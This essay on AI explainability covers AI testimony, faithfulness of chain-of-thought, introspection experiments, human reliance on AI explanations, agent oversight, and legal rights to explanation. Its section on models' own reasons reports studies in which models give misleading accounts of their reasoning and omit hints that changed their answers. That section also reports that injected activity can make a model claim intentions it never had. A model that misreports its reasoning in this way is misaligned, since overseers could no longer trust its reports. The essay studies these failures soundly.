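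Some philosophers think a hearer can believe a speaker without first knowing the speaker's record. According to Tyler Burge, people are entitled to accept anything they understand that is presented to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Taken literally, this covers the agent's message. But Goldman shows how easily this entitlement can disappear. In his example, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed and hear someone describe the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

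An agent that hasn't opened the applicant's record but reports that the missed payment has gone from it is like the blindfolded speaker. Goldman suggests that children may learn to believe people partly because the speakers they hear early in life talk about things that both speaker and child can see. That experience is a poor guide to language models, which can write as confidently about a file they have never had access to as about one they have just opened.

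Richard Moran argued in 2005 that treating testimony as evidence leaves out what is special about telling. We trust a footprint less once we learn that someone left it on purpose to make us believe something, but we want speakers to tell us things on purpose. According to Moran, a person who tells us something gives us an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth, so we believe the person and not only the sentence.

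On this view, the agent can't give testimony unless it can answer for what it says, and it is doubtful that present systems can. Its company could give the assurance instead. The tribunal that made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's false statement in effect treated the statement as the airline's own. But many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, which comes close to withholding any assurance. The applicant may then have good evidence for the 30 days without anyone having given an assurance of it.

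She could also treat the message as an instrument reading. Relying on a thermometer doesn't involve taking anyone's word, so checking it against another thermometer insults nobody. This view fits the scoring model naturally, since the model turns a fixed list of inputs into a number that the bank can compare with actual defaults. It fits a chatbot less well. Engineers can calibrate a thermometer because it measures one thing in one way, while a chatbot takes questions about anything, and a change of wording can change its answer. Much of its output also derives from what people have written, and, as with a rumour, nobody can name the original source.

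The evidence view seems to fit best, and the evidence is easiest to calibrate in the case of instruments. But as Moran's view implies, even if the applicant's agent were extremely accurate, she would have no one who has to answer to her if the 30-day figure turned out to be wrong.

### When a model gives its own reasons

If the applicant asks a language model why it gave an answer, she might expect it to know better than anyone else. Psychologists have long doubted the same assumption about people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations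 often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that people often infer the causes of their choices from common beliefs about why people choose things, rather than observing those causes directly.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this research when discussing similar results for language models. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer always came first. The models started to favour the first option, but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their answers.

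Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions and counted how often the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their figures as 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six kinds of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, and another AI model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged this. The rate was 70 percent overall, but it ranged from 40 percent for one model to 90 percent for another. It also depended on the hint. (The table omits the sixth kind,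 which only changed the order of the options.)

| What the hint suggested | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 2,034 | 54% |
| The question's data listed it as the answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone had got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79% |

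The percentages depend heavily on the method. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75 percent of the hints, about twice the earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient. Judging the same answers in a different way raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 percent. Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, in which case they had nothing to acknowledge. This could matter most in the first row, where few answers changed. These problems probably don't account for every omission. The experiment also tests only whether a model mentions one factor, not whether the rest of its account is true. A model's account can be false even when there is no hint, as Claude's was when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

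Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 88 percent of the influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning, but only 29 percent mentioned it in the final answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are often short, but users miss the information either way.

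### Can a model report its internal states?

A model that leaves out a hint may still have some access to its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, which excludes a model's statement that it is a neural network if it says so only because it was trained to. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, so a model with an impulse to write "love" doesn't count as introspecting merely because it writes "I am thinking about love".

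To test this, Lindsey put concepts into Claude's internal activity. For the concept "dust", he recorded the activity that followed the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to Claude's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed one before it had written the concept's name, and then named the concept correctly, in about 20 percent of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the result. But most trials failed. In one, Claude denied noticing an injected thought but still mentioned the injected concept, saying that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

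In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense. Claude called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activity before that point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that Claude consulted its earlier states, but also that someone who can alter those states can make it claim an intention it never had.

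*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that Claude may only have noticed that something was unusual. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activity was too strong could detect injections without any self-knowledge. The researchers therefore added trials in which they left the model's activity unaltered but used a prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with some concept. They couldn't alter Claude's activity, so they used models with public parameters. On the original test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected some injections and raised very few false alarms, as Claude had, and Llama's results were substantially better than Claude's. But both models often reported the prompts as injections. When they could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that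 nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers evidence for it. The study changed a model's internal activity without changing the visible text, and found that the model's reports depended on the change. It also found signs that, before answering, the model processes information about its state and regulates whether to report it.

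Some of the more useful results may not require introspection in this strict sense. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and found that a model did this better than another model with the same information. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects often failed this comparison with outsiders. In an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, models learned to make choices using randomly generated weights and could then report the weights accurately. If the bank trained a language model to score applicants by the toy rule, the model might likewise report that a missed payment lowers the score by 0.5. But it could be reporting a stored fact about its habits, like a clerk who knows that she is strict about missed payments but doesn't notice that something else decided today's case.

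A model's explanation is therefore better evidence of what influenced a decision than of what didn't. If a language model that handles loan applications writes that it counted a foreign birthplace against someone, the bank has good reason to investigate, although the explanation could be false. If the explanation doesn't mention birthplace, the bank has learned little, since three in ten of the answers influenced by a hint in Young's study didn't mention the hint. To find out whether birthplace matters, the bank can change only the birthplace in several hundred test applications and see whether the decisions change.

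## Do explanations help people rely on a system when they should?

Designers of explainable AI often assume that seeing how a system works lets people explain what it does, that explanations lead people to trust it, and that people who trust it will use it well. Researchers have tested all three assumptions by giving people a task, an imperfect AI system and different kinds of explanation.

### Two ways to go wrong

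Calibrated reliance means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. People can err by accepting wrong outputs or rejecting right ones, so an experimenter has to count the two errors separately.

Suppose the bank's officers review 100 of the model's forecasts that a borrower will or won't repay, and 80 of the forecasts are right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
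| --- | --- | --- |
| Right forecasts accepted (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong forecasts accepted (of 20) | 15 | 18 |
| All forecasts accepted | 91 | 96 |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 5 = 81 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

In the last row, an officer who rejects a forecast is assumed to reverse it, which works because there are only two possible answers. With the explanations, the officers catch two wrong forecasts instead of five, and they would do just as well by accepting every forecast unread. A manager who looked only at acceptance would still think the explanations had worked.

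The result depends on how accurate the model is. The explanations made officers 2.5 percentage points more likely to accept a right forecast and 15 points more likely to accept a wrong one. If a fraction a of the forecasts is right, the share of correct decisions changes by

0.025a − 0.15(1 − a)

This is negative when a is 0.8 but positive when a is above about 0.86. If the model had been right 90 percent of the time, the same explanations would have improved the officers' results, even though they would still have made errors harder to catch. So in an experiment with a very accurate system, explanations can improve results just by persuading people to agree with the system.

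### Visible formulas and highlighted words

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people priced flats with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and predictions, apart from one flat. Some people also saw the model's formula, which in the New York version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula used either two or eight features of the flat.

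People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. On average, they would have done better to copy the predictions exactly.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added over a million dollars for the bathrooms alone. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The difference disappeared when a message warned people about the unusual combination of rooms, and it was also absent in an experiment where people wrote down their own price before they saw the model.

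Several earlier studies had found that explanations helped people make decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in nearly all of these studies the AI system did better alone than the person and system did together. In one, people sorted real hotel reviews from fake ones with 51 percent accuracy on their own and 75 percent with the system's help, but the system alone scored 87 percent. Anything that made people agree with the system more often would have raised their scores.

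Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks at which people and the system were about equally good. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 percent right and the system alone 84 percent. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence got 89 percent right. When LIME also highlighted the words that influenced the answer, people got 88 percent right. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

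*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, using standard deviations to compare them because they scored performance differently. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations made no significant difference.

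The relative skill of the person and the system mattered much more. In one experiment, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. When the same set-up was used to detect fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the system. If so, explanations may be least useful to people who are bad at the task and need more help.

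An update by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53, and still did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed significantly larger gains over people working alone. This is probably the best broad evidence for explanations, but the same gains would appear if explanations persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were. The researchers also treat the finding as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

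### When the system writes its own reasons

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons support the answer but may have little to do with how the model reached it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The last column of the table shows the average of people's accuracy when the model was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

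| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links without explanations raised acceptance of right answers and cut acceptance of wrong ones by ten percentage points, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. People often accepted wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

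Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the error. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so the share is about half. People accepted wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself like this, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent. A model that wrote more carefully might avoid such contradictions and still give wrong answers.

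Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations clearly helped people answer LSAT questions. People answered ten questions and were shown ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Those who saw only the model's answers got 48.5 percent right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5 percent, more than the model's 60 percent. Those shown explanations accepted more of the right answers (89.2 percent compared with 62.5) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5 percent compared with 27.5). Persuasion can't account for the extra corrections, because it would have made people correct fewer wrong answers.

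The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent when people saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 49 percent, but made people more confident.

The difference is probably because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an explanation, whereas checking a verbal account of a pattern means working through the shapes again. But this doesn't explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit on the LSAT. They used explanations written by experts, and when Cohen and colleagues reused those, people got only 55.5 percent right. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been clearer. Each group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating.

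Another idea is to give people arguments for and against the AI's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted about 61 percent of the right answers and 53 percent of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 75 and 58 percent, and those who saw arguments for and against it accepted 68 and 47 percent.

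Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who read the model's full reasoning were equally accurate overall, at 60.4 percent. Each group also made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 53 to 47 percent could easily be due to chance.

### Checking an agent's work

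An agent may take dozens of steps, and an error can be in any of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was supervising the agent.

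People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. They recognised 39 percent of the wrong results when they saw the steps as a flowchart, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks were not quite comparable. The researchers then built an interface around such a list. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

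*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people who oversaw agents. They tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but often in ways that could not reveal a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.

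Suppose our applicant's agent reports that it found the credit agency's complaint form, filled it in, attached her statements and sent it. Every step is sensible, so she may not suspect that the agent disputed the wrong payment. A copy of the form would show her the mistake in a few seconds.

### Trust and good use

Some evidence supports the assumption that explanations produce trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation across 90 studies. There is much weaker evidence that trust leads people to use a system well. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted a system more were more likely to follow its advice, whether the advice was good or bad, and trust had no significant correlation with the accuracy of their decisions.

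Trust can also change while behaviour stays the same. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets out the evidence for each claim in an AI answer. With this interface, people reported trusting the model less but relied on it about as much as before. In the first experiment with flats, people were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, yet followed both equally closely. Asking the bank's officers how much they trust the model therefore won't show whether they rely on it sensibly.

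### The feeling of understanding

People often think they understand how things work until they have to explain them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. People rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, and afterwards rated their own understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

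One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. An officer who has used the scoring model daily for a year could easily make this mistake. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they can quickly get from a search engine or an AI.

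An explanation can strengthen people's feeling that they understand a system without adding much to their understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Michael Chromik and colleagues, in which people who had seen explanations felt that they understood a model but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. People also tend to generalise beyond what an explanation covers, a problem that *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) tries to reduce. If the bank tells an officer that a missed payment took 0.5 off one applicant's score, she may conclude that a missed payment always takes off 0.5. That is true of the toy rule, but in a network the penalty might depend on income.

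The bank could test the officer's understanding by asking her to predict new scores. Under the toy rule, someone with an income of 60 and two missed payments scores 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, and the bank refuses the loan. If the officer can't work this out, she doesn't understand the rule, even if it seemed clear when she read it.

But people can predict a model's output without knowing when it is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes this distinction in proposing a way to measure how well reasons help people judge answers. An officer who knows the toy rule by heart could still fail to notice that a missed payment belongs to a stranger. Predicting the model correctly may even make people's own judgments worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who correctly guessed the model's inflated price for the odd flat may then have kept their own estimates too close to it.

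### Making an answer cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For example, most people would take a while to find out whether 8,051 is a prime number. If a system answers "no, because it is 83 × 97", they can check this with one multiplication, without knowing how the system found the factors. This would explain why both the links in Kim's experiment and the contradiction about Brazil helped.

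People also overrely on a system at least partly because they decide that checking its answers isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that on harder tasks people used explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers. They accepted more wrong answers when the explanations were harder to understand, and fewer when they could earn a bigger bonus for good work.

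Suppose one of the model's forecasts in five is wrong, and each wrong one later costs an officer 30 minutes. A check that always finds the error saves her 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average. She would lose time on a ten-minute check and gain from a one-minute check. (Her calculation leaves out what a wrong refusal costs the applicant, so the bank may want her to do the ten-minute check anyway.)

Explanations can make people check the evidence less often, even when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026), people judged factual claims with an AI system's help and could easily open the underlying evidence. They used the evidence in every version of the experiment, but less often when the system also gave an explanation. They went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. This suggests putting the evidence where people will see it before they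 read the explanation.

Some designs make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking them for their own answer first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that this may reduce overreliance but takes effort. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites evidence that such designs reduce overreliance without making reliance more appropriate. In the bank's case, officers might catch more than five of the 20 wrong forecasts but also reject more than four of the 80 right ones.

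A more promising design corrects a mistake that the person is likely to make. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) cites work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who found that contrastive explanations helped people improve their own decisions, especially when the contrast addressed a likely misconception. If officers tend to assume that a high income makes up for any number of missed payments, the system could show why this applicant's income doesn't.

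"One missed payment: −0.5" is a faithful explanation of the toy rule's result, but the refused applicant can't tell from it that the payment was a stranger's. If the letter also gave the lender, the date and the last digits of the account, she could see at once that the account wasn't hers.

The officer has a harder problem, because nobody can check today whether an applicant will default next year. Fok and Weld think most tasks are similarly hard to check, whatever explanation the system gives. Knowing that the model does much worse with self-employed borrowers than with salaried ones may help the officer more than an explanation would. She still wouldn't know how the model works, but she would have a reason to look harder at its forecasts for self-employed borrowers.

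The bank can test whether any of this helps by giving its officers old applications from borrowers it already knows repaid or defaulted. The test should include enough wrong forecasts to measure how often officers accept them, as well as how often they reject correct ones.

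## Who is owed an explanation, and does disclosure provide one?

A credit officer wants an explanation mainly to find out whether a model's forecast is right. An applicant who was refused a loan may also want to know whether the bank treated her fairly, and to hold someone to account if it didn't. The model's good forecasting record doesn't help her do either.

### The case for a right

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Its hero, Josef K., goes through the courts and is executed without learning the charge or the rules. He can't avoid punishment by changing his behaviour, and he can't show that the court has made a mistake. Vredenburgh sees something similar in Washington, D.C., where the city used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and teachers could find nobody to explain the results.

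Vredenburgh's name for what these people lack is informed self-advocacy. It consists of the abilities to have a say in the rules, to plan one's life around them, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. The argument from there to a right has five steps:

1. People can't reasonably avoid some institutions, because these have power over them or control important goods such as credit.
2. Such an institution is legitimate and fair only if the people subject to it can advocate for themselves.
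3. They can't do this unless decision-makers explain the rules and the reasons for them.
4. Providing these explanations has a tolerable cost.
5. So decision-makers owe people explanations.

One objection to the third step is that evidence of unfairness would be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, kept failing to get low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that fact alone. But Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position wouldn't know what the score meant or whether employers had any good reason to use it.

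Vredenburgh limits the burden on decision-makers by limiting what they owe. They must state the rule in general terms, give the main reasons for it, and tell people what they can do to meet it. The bank would have to say what generally causes people to repay loans, but not what caused this particular refusal, so the proposal differs from the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues. Experts would help people use the information free of charge, as caseworkers help people who claim welfare benefits.

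Knowing the general rule a system follows can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government checked for overpaid benefits with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The algorithm would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight, and the government would demand money back. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases.

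### What the refused applicant needs

Our applicant's case is harder for Vredenburgh because the mistake is in her record and not in the rule. In Creel's terms, Vredenburgh asks mainly for functional transparency, while the applicant needs run transparency. Vredenburgh does accept that lenders may owe more personal explanations in societies where credit makes a large difference to people's lives. The applicant seems to need at least this much:

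| What she needs to know | What she can do with it | Who can tell her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lender, date and account behind the missed payment | Show that it isn't hers | The credit agency, or the bank if it kept the record |
| The rule and the cut-off | Check her score, and see that an income of 50 thousand would be enough | The bank |
| Why the bank counts missed payments, and on what evidence | Argue that the rule is unfair | The managers who approved the model |
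| What helps people like her to repay | Plan her next application | The bank or an independent adviser |
| Who can reverse the refusal | Appeal | The bank, or a regulator if the bank won't answer |

Only the second row requires anyone to understand how the model computes a score, and the bank can test the effect of a higher income even if the model is opaque.

### Is there really such a right?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that the explanations people want exist. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. She may want to know whether loan history counts because it shows that people handle credit responsibly, or only because it correlates with wealth. She is asking for reasons, and Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. The bank may have reasons,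 but it usually doesn't disclose them. Taylor adds that a right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of bank managers, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

Outcomes are the best evidence on some questions, such as whether the bank refuses people born abroad more often than others with similar finances. They are much less useful to one person with a stranger's debt on her record, because the bank's overall figures would still look excellent if it made this mistake once in 3,000 applications. If the problem is that the bank doesn't disclose its reasons, that seems to be an argument for requiring it to disclose them.

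Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right. Mistakes in credit records, however, are not especially rare. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2013 that about 5 percent of consumers had an error in a credit report that could lead to worse loan terms. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that these people need access to their records more than they need explanations. That is partly true, but a loan applicant has no reason to check her record until she knows that it mattered to the decision.

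Cordasco and Véliz base another objection on a trade-off between explanation and accuracy. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and can be independently checked. Requiring such explanations makes decisions worse when people have to discover the criteria as they go, as they might when choosing a research director. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require one. The objection is weaker for loans, where the bank knows in advance that it wants to predict repayment and where, as Rudin reports, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones.

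Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, thinks people must be able to explain the decision but not necessarily the AI system. The bank could use an opaque model to find applications with suspicious records, and have an officer decide each case on grounds she can state without mentioning the model. This would meet most of Vredenburgh's demands. The danger is that the officer decides based on the model's output and finds acceptable grounds afterwards.

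### Do machines face a stricter test than people?

People can sincerely give reasons for a choice they didn't make, even when no model is involved. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue from such evidence in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to a double standard. They quote a researcher saying that a well-dressed young person has a better chance with a human credit checker than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke". People still accept a few sentences of reasons from such a checker, but a committee of Britain's House of Lords wanted to keep AI systems out of decisions that substantially affect people's lives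 unless they could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think such reasons should be enough from machines too.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that reasons are sometimes not enough. On Lion Air Flight 610, a false sensor reading caused software to push the Boeing 737 Max's nose down, and 189 people died. Investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, because engineers could change that. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would not have revealed this. Günther and Kasirzadeh think people are more responsible for what software does because they can inspect and redesign it much more easily than a brain.

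They also argue that some networks have no reasons anyone could state. An image classifier might depend on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of a pixel. No ordinary belief corresponds to this, so a statement such as "it thinks dogs have four legs" would be made up. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only an explanation of the design is left.

The Boeing case shows that engineers and investigators need design explanations, but it doesn't show that passengers or loan applicants do. If nobody can put the calculation of a network like the one in the pixel case into words, a description of its design won't give an applicant reasons either. This seems to be a better reason not to use such a network for loans than to publish its design.

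Two other replies concern what makes opacity in people tolerable. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, points out that people's hidden processes are much alike and have long been familiar, whereas AI systems differ from each other and change quickly. Regulators know roughly how a prejudiced loan officer behaves, but a model may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for.

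Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, observes that giving a reason often changes what a person does next. An officer who tells our applicant that one missed payment was decisive puts herself under pressure to treat the next applicant the same way, even if she thought of the reason only after deciding. When LIME produces the same explanation for a model's decision, the model does not change. The bank could make up for this by adopting the stated reason as a policy and testing whether the model follows it.

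These replies justify different tests for people and machines, but not necessarily stricter ones for machines in every respect. An officer can answer questions and commit herself to a reason, but she can't forget on request that an applicant was born abroad and then decide the case again. The bank can run this kind of test on its model by resubmitting the same application with only the birthplace changed.

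### What disclosure leaves out

Companies often respond to demands for accountability by publishing information. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of this approach in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018). Information does little good if nobody has the power to act on it. An organisation can publish so much that the important part is hard to find, and people can see the inside of a system without understanding it. Systems also change, so what people see may be out of date. The bank could run into all four of these problems if it published its 200,000 lines of code and last year's model but had no office to handle complaints.

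Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* that experts often have good reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If they must justify themselves to outsiders, they may invent reasons that outsiders will accept, or do only what they can defend in public. Suppose an experienced loan officer can tell that a fishing business with irregular income is sound, but can't prove it to an auditor who knows nothing about fishing. If she has to justify each loan, she may start refusing such businesses. Nguyen accepts that transparency also helps detect bias and corruption, so the loss of expertise is sometimes worth it. The officer could reduce that loss by explaining her decisions to another expert, but the two might share prejudices.

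Joshua Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that no system is wholly inscrutable. Somebody chose its purpose and decided that it was good enough to use, and others can demand the reasons for that decision. They can also examine its inputs, outputs and effects. In *Transparency As Design Publicity* (2019), Loi, Ferrario and Viganò similarly propose that an account of a system should include its goals and a measure of how far it achieves them.

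Kroll's claim is compatible with essential opacity in Humphreys's sense, because people can know what a network is for and how well it works without following its steps. If Kroll is right, the bank can't use the network's complexity as an excuse. If the model does much worse with self-employed people, the bank either knew this and accepted it or failed to check. The claim is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, whose developer may never have considered loans. But a bank that used one to assess applicants would itself have decided that it was fit for the job.

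### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. A company that relies on contract or consent must let people put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Recital 71, a non-binding note to the regulation, adds a right to "an explanation of the decision reached". Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

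The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the meaning of that phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result may help. If the company thinks the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests. Companies might use this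 step to delay.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Whoever used the system to make the decision, here the bank, must provide the explanation. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, as the leasing association Leaseurope notes. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

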